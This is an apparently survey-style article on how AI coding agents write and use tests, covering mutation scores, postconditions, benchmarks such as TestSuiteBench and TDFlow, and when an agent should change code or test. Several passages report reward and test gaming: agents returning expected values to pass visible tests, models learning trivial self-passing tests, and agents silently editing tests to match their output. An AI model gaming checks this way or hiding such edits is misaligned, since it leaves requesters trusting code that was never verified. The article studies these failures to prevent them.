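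Researchers still use CodeT's agreement rule, and they now also use it to filter tests. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) first tries to improve the programs and the tests separately, then runs them against each other and discards the tests that the rule marks as invalid.

### Measuring a check against a known solution

With a reference solution, researchers can measure the quality of tests directly. They mainly use three measures:

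- **Validity** is whether a test gives the right verdict on the reference solution. A valid reproduction test fails before the reference fix and passes after it. For entirely new software there is no earlier version, so a valid test is one that passes on the reference program.
- **Coverage** is how much of a program the tests run. Line coverage is the share of its lines, and branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes at its decision points, such as both outcomes of each "if".
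- **Mutation score** is the share of deliberately broken versions of a program that a test suite detects. *JUGE* (2021), which describes a platform for comparing test generators, explains the usual procedure: a tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing an arithmetic operator, and runs the tests on the altered version, or mutant. If any test fails, the suite has "killed" the mutant.

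A small example shows how these measures differ. Here is a reference program for the discount code, with amounts in cents:

```python
def price(subtotal, code=None):
    if code == "TENOFF" and subtotal > 100_00:
        return subtotal * 9 // 10
    return subtotal
```

Suppose one test suite runs the function on a $120 order and a $50 order, both with the code, but contains no assertions. A second suite runs the same orders and asserts that they cost $108 and $50. A third adds an assertion that a $100 order costs $100. All three contain only valid tests, but they detect very different numbers of mutants.

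| | No assertions | $120 and $50 orders | $120, $50 and $100 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `>=` | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| `and` becomes `or` | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| `9` becomes `8` | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| The last line returns 0 | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| **Line coverage** | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Mutation score** | 0% | 75% | 100% |

Coverage cannot distinguish between the suites because it records only which lines ran. For this reason, *TestGenEval* (2024), a benchmark for test generation, reports mutation scores alongside coverage. It cites earlier research in which mutation score predicted whether tests find bugs much better than coverage did, and notes that mutation score is harder to inflate.

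A test suite with a perfect mutation score can still accept a wrong program. A program that takes a flat $12 off every order over $100 would pass all three assertions, but this doesn't affect the score because that program is not among the four mutants. The score also assumes that the reference program is correct. If the owner had wanted to include orders of exactly $100, the mutant with `>=` would be the right program, and the third suite's last 25 points would come from rejecting it.

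### Valid tests that miss most mutants

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent measurement. The researchers gave agents a specification, typically about 5,600 words long, for each of 165 open-source command-line applications. The agents had to write a complete test suite from the specification alone. In separate runs, the same agents wrote the applications themselves, and the researchers checked these against reference suites with a median of 679 tests.

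The researchers made an average of 74 mutants per application, each breaking one requirement. They tried to keep each fault narrow, and 73% of the mutants fail exactly one test in the reference suite. The first two columns of figures in the table are about the agents' tests, and the last is about their code.

| Model | Valid tests (%) | Mutation score (%) | Reference tests its code passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
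| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1 | 55.5 | 91.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3 | 50.1 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2 | 37.9 | 86.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4 | 37.7 | 86.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1 | 28.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1 | 19.3 | 65.4 |

On average, 88% of the agents' tests were valid and the agents' code passed 82% of the reference tests, but no agent's mutation score reached 60%. The agents generally understood what the software should do, and few of their tests would have rejected a correct program. The tests' main weakness was that they would have accepted many wrong programs.

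One cause was the size of the suites. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contain, while Claude Opus 5 wrote only about 9% fewer. The agents also missed combinations of inputs. For example, the code-search program ast-grep has a command that accepts several files, and one mutant ignores every file after the first. Claude Opus 5 tested the command with two files and caught the fault, but Sol missed it because it tested with only one.

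Other tests triggered the faulty behaviour but didn't check it closely enough. One mutant produces a script for the wrong command shell, Zsh instead of Elvish. Claude Opus 5's test requested the Elvish script but checked only that the result was long and mentioned some commands, so the Zsh script passed.

Unclear specifications don't explain the low scores. When Egashira and colleagues also gave Sol the reference program, so that it could look up the right output for any input, its share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Raising Sol's reasoning setting from low to its highest helped more, increasing its mutation score from 31.3% to 46.5% at about five times the cost. Combining the test suites of Claude Opus 5, Sol and Gemini helped little. Together they detected 59% of the mutants, compared with 54% for Claude Opus 5 alone.

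An agent can also apply mutation testing to its own work by breaking its program on purpose and checking that a test fails. This would validate the test for the $100 order, which the red step could not. Claude Opus 5 appeared to create mutants without being asked on 33 of the 165 applications, and on 149 it wrote a trial program to run its tests against. These habits may help explain its lead, but the researchers did not test whether other models would do better if required to adopt them.

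The scores don't mean that an agent would miss half of its own mistakes, because the mutants are deliberately hard to detect. A program that fails 18% of the reference tests probably has broader faults that a modest suite could expose. The reference suite has a perfect score because the researchers kept only the mutants it detects, so that score isn't a fair standard for a human tester. On the other hand, the specifications were unusually helpful, since the researchers derived them from the reference tests and refined them repeatedly. For 30 applications with substantial official documentation, the researchers gave Sol that documentation instead, and its mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. A one-sentence request gives an agent even less information.

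### Postconditions that are correct but incomplete

A contract's postcondition can also be too weak to exclude wrong programs, like the formula that accepted any prime factor instead of the largest. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, call a postcondition partial if it accepts every correct result but also some wrong ones, and full if it accepts only the correct ones.

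*POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) measured how often language models write complete postconditions for 420 Python and Java functions from 121 open-source projects. A set of postconditions counted as correct if the original function never violated it while the project's own tests ran. To count as complete, it also had to detect every one of the function's mutants, usually more than 20. The table shows single-attempt results, averaged across both languages and three kinds of input (the code, a description of the function, or both).

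| Model | Correct (%) | Correct and complete (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3 | 25.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9 | 20.7 |
| LLaMA-4 | 21.4 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.8 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.0 | 4.4 |

Claude wrote correct postconditions more often than GPT-5 but complete ones less often, so ranking the models by correctness alone would have been misleading. Even with five tries per function, Claude produced at least one correct set of postconditions for 82.2% of functions but at least one complete set for only 29.2%. These models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but the TestSuiteBench results suggest that checks that are correct but too weak remain a problem.

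Zhang and Zhai examined 50 mutants that went undetected by correct but incomplete sets of postconditions written by GPT-5 or Claude. In 78% of these cases, the postconditions constrained the return value too loosely, for instance by checking its type or a broad range instead of the result of the calculation. In another 16%, they did not detect a change to an object's state.

Incorrect postconditions usually had more mundane causes. Of 50 sampled, 54% misused the contract notation and 34% required behaviour that neither the code nor its description supported. A short guide to the notation raised Claude's correctness from 62.9% to 81.4%, but its completeness only from 20.7% to 28.3%. An agent could find many notation errors by running the postcondition, but a loose one produces no error message.

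The gap between correctness and completeness was widest when the models saw only the description. An agent that writes its checks before its code is in much the same position. But a model that sees the code can copy an existing bug into the postcondition, and the benchmark would not reveal this because it treats the original code as correct.

### Tests for bug fixes

The agents in TestSuiteBench had long, precise specifications. An ordinary bug report gives much less information, and far fewer of the tests written from it may be valid. REAgent, which expands an issue into a structured requirement before fixing it, writes ten test scripts per issue. Kuang and colleagues count a script as correct only if its reproduction tests expose the bug and pass after the real fix, and its regression tests pass both before and after the fix.

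When prompted directly for tests, a model wrote correct scripts about 13% of the time. With REAgent, the average rose from 23% after one round of refinement to 46% after four, according to the paper's text, but the six individual results it lists, for two models on three benchmarks, average about 22% and 44%. After four rounds, these results range from 30.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection in several programming languages, to 56.1% for Qwen-Plus on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 Python issues.

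Even at the end, more than half of the scripts were usually wrong. Some may have failed to expose the bug and others may have rejected the correct fix, but the reported percentages don't separate the two errors. The scripts were still useful as a group. REAgent accepts a fix outright if it passes all ten, and otherwise uses the number it passes to guide further work. When a model's direct judgement of the requirement replaced the tests, the share of issues resolved fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points. A set of unreliable tests can help an agent choose between two fixes, even if it is a poor basis for deciding that the work is done.

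### Human-written and self-written tests compared

Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025), in *TDFlow*, tested how much better an agent performs when people have written the tests. Their system, TDFlow, divides the work among several language-model agents with narrow roles:

1. If nobody has supplied reproduction tests, one agent writes them from the issue description.
2. Another reads the project's code and proposes a change to it.
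3. The system runs all the tests. For each one that fails, a further agent uses a debugger to find the cause and writes a report.
4. The system passes the reports back to the agent that proposes changes, for up to ten rounds.

The researchers ran TDFlow on SWE-bench Verified in two ways. In one, they gave it the human-written tests that the benchmark normally hides. In the other, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the reproduction tests. GPT-5 did the rest of the work in both cases.

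| | Human-written tests | Self-written tests |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved | 94.3% | 68.0% |
| Average cost per issue | $1.01 | $4.12 |

The paper's introduction gives 69.8% for self-written tests, but its results section and table give 68.0%. TDFlow could not run 45 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, mostly because it needs to run and debug each test individually. The 94.3% figure matches 429 of the remaining 455 tasks.

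TDFlow resolved 93.3% of the issues for which every self-written test was valid, almost the same as with human-written tests. Han and colleagues conclude that who wrote a test doesn't matter as long as the test reproduces the bug, and that writing such tests is the main remaining obstacle to fully automatic repair.

The experiment doesn't fully establish this conclusion. Issues for which a model writes only valid tests are probably clearer and easier than the rest, so TDFlow might have resolved most of them with poorer tests too. Its success rate on the remaining issues may therefore not rise to 93%, even with valid tests. A fairer comparison would take the issues for which the model wrote only valid tests and measure how often TDFlow resolves them with human-written tests, or with deliberately damaged ones.

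TDFlow's design also makes bad tests especially harmful, because the system cannot change a test once work on the fix has begun. The researchers give this as the main reason it does worse than other leading systems when it writes its own tests. An agent that can revise its tests can recover from a false fail, although it has to decide whether the test or the code is wrong. It may also have made the same mistake in both, which produces a matched failure, where the code passes the agent's own tests but fails independent ones.

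The two percentages also measure different things. With human-written tests, TDFlow could see the tests that would decide its score, so 94.3% is the rate at which it passed known tests. When it wrote its own tests, it was still scored on hidden ones. An agent that can see the final tests might make them pass without fixing the bug, for example by returning the expected values. TDFlow's restrictions, which included stopping the agents from changing the test files, were meant to prevent this.

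Three programmers then inspected 800 runs, 500 on SWE-bench Verified and 300 on SWE-bench Lite, and found seven cases of such test hacking, which the researchers counted as failures. All 800 runs used human-written tests, so the low figure isn't evidence of how agents treat tests they wrote themselves.

### Errors in the human-written tests

The human-written tests in this comparison also had faults. In OpenAI's 2026 audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems, at least six software engineers reviewed each problem. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow and required particular implementation details, such as the function name `get_annotation`. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for behaviour that the description did not request. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

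One task with tests that were too wide comes from SymPy, a Python library for mathematics. The task was to fix a function that missed one of the solutions to an equation in modular arithmetic. The project's developers had fixed two other problems in the same change, and the benchmark's tests cover all three. Models often made the requested fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two problems, which were not in the task description.

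Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark's problems contain errors, well below the one-sixth in which OpenAI found flaws.

Tests that are too narrow or too wide reject correct solutions, whereas the agents' tests in TestSuiteBench usually accepted the reference program but also let many faulty versions pass. This difference arises partly because developers wrote the SWE-bench tests to accompany one particular fix, and the benchmark later applied them to fixes by agents that had never seen that fix.

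The flaws also make TDFlow's results harder to interpret. The human-written tests gave TDFlow a check on its work, but they also supplied details missing from the issue description, such as the function name a test requires. An agent that writes its own tests has to guess those details. Some of the 26-point difference may therefore come from problems that are nearly impossible to solve from the description alone.

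## When a self-written test fails, should the agent change the code or the test?

If a test expects a $120 order to cost $108 and the program returns $118, the failure shows only that the test and the program disagree. Human programmers have long had to work out which one is wrong. In *Is This a Bug or an Obsolete Test?*, Hao, Lan and colleagues (2013) trained a classifier on past test failures to tell whether the cause was a bug in the code or an obsolete test. An obsolete test was right before the software changed, but a self-written test may never have been right, because the agent wrote it minutes earlier from the same instruction as the code.

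### The four cases

The code and the test can each be right or wrong, which gives four cases. The figures below are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose an agent's code is right 70% of the time and its tests are right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Suppose also that a right test catches all wrong code, that a wrong test rejects right code, and that when both are wrong they share the mistake, so the test passes. Out of 100 runs, the agent would then see:

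| | Test right | Test wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Code right** | 56 correct passes | 14 false fails |
| **Code wrong** | 24 correct fails | 6 false passes |

The test is at fault in 14 of the 38 runs where it fails (37%), and the code is wrong in six of the 62 runs where the test passes (about 10%).

How the agent responds to the 38 failures determines how much of its finished code is right. If it always changes the code until the test passes, it repairs 24 programs and breaks 14. It then finishes with right code in 80 runs, which makes the code exactly as reliable as the tests. If it always changes the test to fit the code, it finishes with right code in 70 runs, as many as it started with. If it always correctly identifies whether the code or the test is wrong, it finishes with right code in 94 runs.

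If every repair succeeds, an agent that correctly tells whether the code or the test is wrong in a fraction *d* of the failures finishes with right code in 56 + 38*d* runs. This exceeds the 80 runs achieved by always blaming the code only if *d* is above 63%, so permission to edit tests helps only an agent that diagnoses failures more accurately than that. Under any of these rules, every run ends with a passing test, so the agent can't tell from the final result how well it chose.

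The assumption that a right test catches all wrong code is optimistic. Even the best agent in TestSuiteBench missed more than 40% of the deliberate faults, and *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that corrected test suites detected at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code. If right tests caught only 30% of the wrong code in the example, 29% of the passes would be wrong, and the test would be at fault in two-thirds of the failures.

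*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which describes a way to train one model to write both code and tests, puts these quantities into a formula for a test's usefulness:

μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00

Here p_u is the probability that the test is right, p_01 is the probability that wrong code passes a right test, and p_00 is the probability that wrong code passes a wrong test. If right code always fails a wrong test, μ is the difference between a right program's chance of passing and a wrong program's chance. In the original example, a right program passes 80% of the time and a wrong one 20%, so μ is 0.6. If right tests catch only 30% of wrong code, a wrong program passes 76% of the time and μ falls to 0.04, so a pass is almost no evidence that the code is right.

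### When the code and the test share a mistake

Errors in the code and the tests are also probably not independent, because the same model reads the same sentence to write both. The next table still has the code right in 70 runs and the tests right in 80, but changes how often their errors coincide.

| Out of 100 runs | Independent errors | Half of the wrong programs have a wrong test | Every wrong test accompanies a wrong program |
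|---|---|---|---|
| Correct passes | 56 | 65 | 70 |
| False fails | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| Correct fails | 24 | 15 | 10 |
| False passes | 6 | 15 | 20 |
| **Failures where the test is at fault** | 37% | 25% | 0% |
| **Passes where the code is wrong** | 10% | 19% | 22% |
| **Right programs after perfect diagnosis** | 94 | 85 | 80 |

As errors in the code and the tests become more closely linked, the agent sees fewer failures and can trust them more, but it can trust passes less. Skill at diagnosing failures also becomes less valuable, because a shared mistake never produces one.

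Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how faulty code in a conversation affects the tests a model writes. They had five models write programs for short tasks and kept one subtly faulty program per task. They then asked for tests either in the same conversation as the faulty code or from the task description alone. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description. Asking the model to reason step by step or to verify its own tests did not close the gap.

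Tests written from the description alone detected more faults than the others, even though they were often less likely to trigger the faulty behaviour. This suggests that their advantage came mainly from more accurate expected outputs, not better inputs. Both detection rates are low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately selected faults that few tests expose. They did not study agents that revise existing tests, but their result suggests that an agent that corrects its test after seeing the code may lose some of the independence it gained by writing the test first.

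Shared assumptions cause trouble in deployed software too. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in a working agent system, describes 12 tests that all passed while the system produced three message windows instead of four. The tests used a heading format that the real caller never produced.

### How wrong tests lead agents to break correct code

In early versions of this practice, the agent could change only the code. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked four models to write a program and ten tests for each problem. If any test failed, the model revised the program, for up to two rounds. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval+ problems solved when the model saw the details of each failure. HumanEval+ is a version of the HumanEval problems with many more hidden tests.

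| Model | First attempt | After feedback from self-written tests | After feedback from the benchmark's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.4 | 92.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 79.3 | 94.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 67.1 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 75.6 | 84.1 |

All four models could use reliable feedback to improve their programs, and all four made their programs worse with their own tests.

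In one example, GPT-4o wrote a correct program for `can_arrange`, a function that should return the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, counting from zero. For the list 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, the answer is 3. But one of the model's tests, on a different list, expected 1 instead of 4. When that test failed, the model abandoned its correct interpretation of the problem and broke the program.

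The four cases explain why this happened so often on easy problems. About 90% of GPT-4o's individual tests on HumanEval had the right expected output, but all ten tests for a problem were right only 59% of the time, and a single wrong test could trigger a revision. But its first programs passed HumanEval's standard tests 92% of the time. If the errors were independent, the tests would have been at fault in about 89% of the failures. This estimate is rough, but Chen and colleagues found that false fails outnumbered correct fails on both HumanEval and MBPP, another set of basic problems.

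On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems, the models' first programs were wrong more often, so a failure was better evidence against the code. GPT-4o improved from 46.0% to 49.1% when it was told only that its program had failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the full details of the failure, fell from 55.8% to 49.3%. A wrong expected value can do more damage than a plain report of failure because it gives the model a specific wrong answer to aim for.

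These models date from 2024. Newer ones write valid tests much more often, but they also write better code, and the proportion of failures caused by bad tests depends on both. An agent whose code is nearly always right should be more suspicious of a failing test than an agent that writes worse code but equally good tests.

Chen and colleagues also tried withholding the expected outputs and verdicts. They gave the model only the test's input and the values of the program's variables at each step, and asked it to judge from these whether the program was behaving as the problem required. GPT-4o then left its correct `can_arrange` program unchanged. Its score on MBPP+, an extended version of MBPP, rose from 76.5% to 79.1%. But with the same method, Claude's score on HumanEval+ fell from 89.0% to 87.2%.

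### Filtering the tests before acting on them

An agent can also keep the expected outputs but try to remove the wrong ones first. Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, found that this is hard because the inputs most likely to expose a fault are also those whose correct outputs are hardest to predict. When they asked Qwen2.5 7B for any valid test of a subtly faulty program, 26% of its inputs exposed the fault and 57% of its expected outputs were correct. When they showed it the program and asked for a test to break it, 40% of the inputs exposed the fault, but only 41% of the expected outputs were correct. In both cases, only 14–15% of the tests combined an input that exposed the fault with a correct expected output.

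The UTGen training method starts from correct programs. A model introduces an error into each one and proposes test inputs, and UTGen keeps the inputs for which the broken and correct programs return different results. The correct program supplies the expected output, so the model learns from tests that expose a fault and have the right answer. Training raised the proportion of tests that both exposed a fault and had the right expected output to 20% for Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen2.5 32B reached 35% with the training, slightly above the 33% of GPT-4o without it.

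UTDebug, the accompanying repair procedure, has two safeguards for the errors that remain:

1. For each test input, the model predicts the expected output eight times. UTDebug takes the most common answer and discards the test if no answer wins a majority.
2. In each round, the model revises the program in response to one failing test. UTDebug keeps the revision only if the program now passes more of the round's tests, usually three, and otherwise restores the earlier version.

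Qwen2.5 7B repaired 37.5% of the faulty programs in a collection based on MBPP when it used UTGen's tests and both safeguards. It repaired 34.4% when UTDebug never restored an earlier version of the code, and 26.2% without the vote on expected outputs. When the model critiqued its own code without tests, it repaired 23.1%.

The vote contributed more, which suggests that wrong expected outputs were the bigger problem in this experiment. But every program in the collection was faulty at the start, so the results provide little evidence about the danger seen in Chen and colleagues' study, where the agent began with a correct program and broke it.

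### Letting the agent revise both

TDD-Agent gives the agent permission to change the test as well. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TDD-Agent*, designed it for functions in existing Python projects. It works as follows:

1. The agent reads the surrounding code and submits tests for the missing function.
2. It writes the function.
3. The system runs the agent's tests and returns the results.
4. If a test fails, a prompt asks the agent whether the code is wrong or incomplete and whether the tests are wrong or insufficient. The agent may revise either or both.
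5. If all the tests pass, another prompt asks whether they cover all the expected behaviour and whether the code still has problems.
6. The cycle continues until the agent decides to stop or has completed ten rounds.

The agent never sees the project's own tests, which are held out for testing at the end. The procedure has no red step, because the agent's tests first run after the function exists.

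Yu and colleagues tested the system on 455 functions from eight projects in the RepoEval benchmark. They also removed parts of the procedure to see which ones mattered. The table gives the percentage of functions that passed the held-out tests.

| Procedure | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only, no revision | 68.4 | 73.6 | 53.0 |
| Code only, revised by rereading it | 72.1 | 81.5 | 54.1 |
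| Tests, then code, no revision | 69.9 | 76.5 | 54.5 |
| Tests, then code, with the tests frozen | 70.1 | 79.6 | 57.4 |
| **Tests, then code, with both open to revision** | **78.2** | **90.8** | **59.3** |

Letting the agent revise its tests added 8 points for GPT-5-mini and 11 for DeepSeek, or about 37 and 51 more functions. Qwen gained only 2 points, about nine functions, which could be chance. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek did slightly worse with tests they could not change than when they had no tests and just reread the code. As in Chen and colleagues' study, a self-written test that the agent could not question was of little use as a guide.

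The comparison does not show which kind of revision helped. Freezing the tests prevents the agent from correcting wrong tests or adding missing ones, while the full system allows both and prompts the agent to expand the tests after every success. A version that allowed additions but no changes to existing tests would separate the two effects. Yu and colleagues ran the agents' tests on the correct functions after each round and found that the revisions generally made the tests more valid and helped them detect more mutants.

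Writing the tests first made little difference when the tests were not run. In a separate experiment on 224 LiveCodeBench problems, the models had to analyse the problem, design three to five tests, work out the expected outputs by hand and then write the program. Removing only the instruction to design tests lowered GPT-5-mini's score from 70.0% to 68.4%, DeepSeek's from 67.9% to 67.3% and Qwen's from 44.9% to 43.8%. *TDD-Agent and Dual-Track Co-Refinement* (2026), a post on Daniel Vaughan's blog, credits the test-first prompt with a gain of 17 to 22 points. That gain is measured against a prompt that asks only for the program, and most of it remains when the prompt asks for the analysis without the tests.

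TDD-Agent also outperformed mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent with general command-line access, by 17 points with GPT-5-mini and by about 6 points with each of the other models. Tests can't explain all of the GPT-5-mini difference, because with TDD-Agent's reading tools and no tests, GPT-5-mini still scored 7 points higher than it did in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5-mini also made about 23 model calls per task in TDD-Agent, compared with 12 in mini-SWE-agent. It ran at a minimal reasoning setting, so a model with a higher setting might gain less from the extra calls.

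DeepSeek usually kept revising after its code first passed its own tests, which may explain why it improved the most. Qwen sometimes stopped while its own tests were still failing. All three models made most of their improvement in the first six or seven rounds.

### Matched failures

Most of the functions that TDD-Agent got wrong passed the agent's final tests but failed the project's. These are matched failures, the false passes in the table of four cases. Yu and colleagues ran the agent's tests from these failures on the correct functions. Some tests passed, so they were too weak to catch the fault, while others failed because their expected outputs were wrong.

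Visible mistakes in choosing between code and test were much less common. Yu and colleagues counted the failed tasks in which an agent changed correct code to satisfy a bad test or discarded a good test to accommodate bad code. The rates were 3.0% for GPT-5-mini, 4.8% for DeepSeek and 8.1% for Qwen, or about three, two and 15 functions. The counts exclude tasks where an agent discarded a good test but its code turned out to be correct anyway.

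The low rates suggest that when a test failed, these agents usually made a reasonable choice between changing the code and changing the test. Their larger problem was that they could base both on the same incomplete or mistaken understanding of the task, so the tests passed and further rounds didn't reveal the error. TDD-Agent's prompt may have contributed by telling the agent to focus its tests on normal usage instead of obscure edge cases.

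### The freedom to correct is the freedom to lower the standard

Suppose an agent makes the following edit while working on `can_arrange`:

```python
assert can_arrange([1, 2, 4, 3, 5]) == 1    # before
assert can_arrange([1, 2, 4, 3, 5]) == 3    # after
```

The new line is correct. The agent may have reread the instruction and worked out that 3 is the last position where the numbers fall. Or it may have run the program, seen it return 3 and copied the result into the test. The edit looks the same either way, but in the second case the agent would have copied a wrong answer just as readily. Beck warned against this kind of copying because it removes the double check.

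This can happen without the agent intending to cheat. If it believes its code is right, the program's output will seem like a reasonable guide to the expected value. Training can make the problem worse. *Code-A1* (2026) describes how a single model that is rewarded for both its code and its tests, and can see the code while it writes the tests, may learn to write trivial tests that its code passes. To avoid this, the paper proposes training one model to write code and a separate model to write tests that break it.

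Data on merged changes give some reassurance about a project's existing tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 114,134 sets of merged changes to 391 Java projects. Changes made with the help of a coding agent were more likely to add tests than those made by people alone, and less likely to modify or delete them. But merged changes do not show what the agent did to its own tests before submitting its work, which is when most revisions of the TDD-Agent kind take place.

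A ban on editing tests prevents this kind of error but also leaves every wrong test in place. In TDD-Agent's experiments, two of the three models lost most of their improvement as a result. As a compromise for agents in general use, Vaughan's post suggests that they leave human-written tests alone and change their own only if a tool confirms that the change raises the mutation score or coverage.

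That rule would stop an agent from deleting an assertion, but not from copying the program's output into a test. If `can_arrange` wrongly returned 1 for the list above, a new test that expected 1 could raise the mutation score by detecting many changes to the program, but it would also make the mistake harder to remove. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring mutation scores on the correct function, which an agent at work does not have.

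### What should justify an edit?

To justify an edit, the agent needs evidence beyond the disagreement between the test and the code. How much evidence it needs depends on how the edit changes which programs the test accepts.

| Edit | Effect on the programs the test accepts | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Repair an import, a file path or the set-up | The test can run, and its standard stays the same | The error message |
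| Add a case or an assertion | Fewer programs pass | A requirement in the instruction, or existing behaviour that should continue |
| Change an expected value | Different programs pass | A source that gives the new value independently of the program's output |
| Loosen or delete an assertion | More programs pass | A sign that the instruction does not require the behaviour |

The failure alone justifies only the repairs in the first row. Adding an assertion cannot create a new false pass, but it can create a false fail if the agent invents a requirement.

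The wording of the instruction is the most direct evidence of whether the code or the test is wrong. In Chen and colleagues' example, the problem description was enough to show that the test's expected value should have been 4, not 1. An agent could check the expected value more reliably by having a fresh session derive it from the instruction and the test input, without seeing the code or its output. Konstantinou and colleagues' results support hiding the code, and UTDebug's vote could filter out occasional mistakes. Neither would help if the model consistently misreads the instruction.

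A program's existing behaviour can provide evidence that does not depend on how the model reads the instruction. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026), the researchers take each test that fails on a changed program and run it on the original version. If it fails there too, they attribute the failure to a badly written test. If it passes there and runs the changed lines, they conclude that the test still describes the old behaviour.

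An agent could use the same procedure for behaviour that its task should leave alone. If a test passed before the agent's change and fails after it, that is good evidence against the new code, and the agent should not edit the test. But when the instruction asks the agent to change the behaviour, a test that passes on the old program may require the very behaviour the requester wanted to remove. A new feature has no old version to run the test on, so the agent can only look for precedents elsewhere in the project.

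Sometimes neither the wording of the instruction nor the existing behaviour of the code settles what value the test should expect. The failure then shows that the instruction is incomplete, and changing either the code or the test is a guess. The agent can ask the requester or, if it has to continue, choose one reading and report that choice with the finished work. If it changed the test without saying so, the test would pass and the requester, who is best placed to clarify the instruction, might not learn that it was incomplete.

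## Do agents do better work when they write tests first?

In *Red/green TDD* (February 2026), Willison advised programmers to tell their coding agents to "Use red/green TDD" (test-driven development), a phrase he says every good model understands. He argues that writing tests first helps protect against code that doesn't work or that nobody needs. The resulting test suite also guards against later mistakes.

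This advice combines three claims:

- An agent that writes and runs tests does better work than one that doesn't.
- Tests do more good if the agent writes them before the code.
- Telling an agent to work in this order improves the result.

Any of these could be true without the others. Tests could help, for example, while the instruction does harm because agents follow it badly. Most of the comparisons below measure a single finished piece of work, so they can't test Willison's argument that tests are useful later, when someone changes the project again.

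### Agents with and without new test files

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 runs on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. The first 3,000 runs used six models in mini-SWE-agent, whose standard prompt recommends testing edge cases but lets the model decide whether, when and how to test. The researchers counted how often each model created a new test file.

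| Model | Issues with a new test file (%) | Issues resolved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4 | 71.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6 | 63.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6 | 61.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4 | 60.0 |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file, yet it resolved more issues than three models that usually did. This doesn't show that the files were useless, because the models also differ in how well they read and write code. GPT-5.2 may also have tested its work in ways that a count of test files would miss, such as running the project's existing tests or trying out a function with a one-line command.

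Comparing runs of the same model avoids the first problem, but the issues still differ in difficulty. DeepSeek resolved 63% of the issues for which it wrote a test file and only 40% of the others, which seems to favour tests. But across all six models, agents that wrote test files ran them more often on issues they failed to resolve (6.45 times on average) than on issues they resolved (4.82). Difficulty could explain both results, because an agent that gives up early may never write a test, and an agent stuck on a hard issue may run the same tests repeatedly.

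The researchers therefore changed the prompt for four of the models and reran each on all 500 issues. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini to write at least one new test file, and told Kimi and DeepSeek to write none. The third column below gives the share of issues on which the agent started or stopped writing test files as requested.

| Model | New instruction | Behaviour changed (%) | Issues resolved, before and after | 95% interval for the change (points) | Change in input tokens |
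|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2 | 359, 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8 | 371, 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.0 | 317, 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 74.6 | 300, 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in issues resolved is statistically significant, but that doesn't prove that the agents were equally effective with and without new test files. Kimi's interval runs from 32 fewer issues resolved to six more, and a loss of 32 would matter to most users. Both models that had to stop writing test files resolved slightly fewer issues, as we would expect if Willison's advice is right, though drops of this size could easily be due to chance.

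Results on individual issues varied a great deal between runs. GPT-5.2 resolved 359 issues under each prompt, but each set included 27 issues that the other didn't. Each model attempted each issue only once per prompt, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the instruction from ordinary variation. Some of the original runs also used an older version of the scaffold. Chen and colleagues therefore do not attribute the differences to the prompts alone.

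The savings are much clearer. Without new test files, Kimi read about half as many tokens per issue and made 35% fewer calls to the model. DeepSeek's savings were smaller but also statistically significant. Gemini's token use barely changed, perhaps because it already wrote test files for most issues.

The contents of the test files may help explain why removing them had so little effect on the results. These two lines both run the discount function on a $120 order:

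```python
print(price(120_00, code="TENOFF"))              # shows the price
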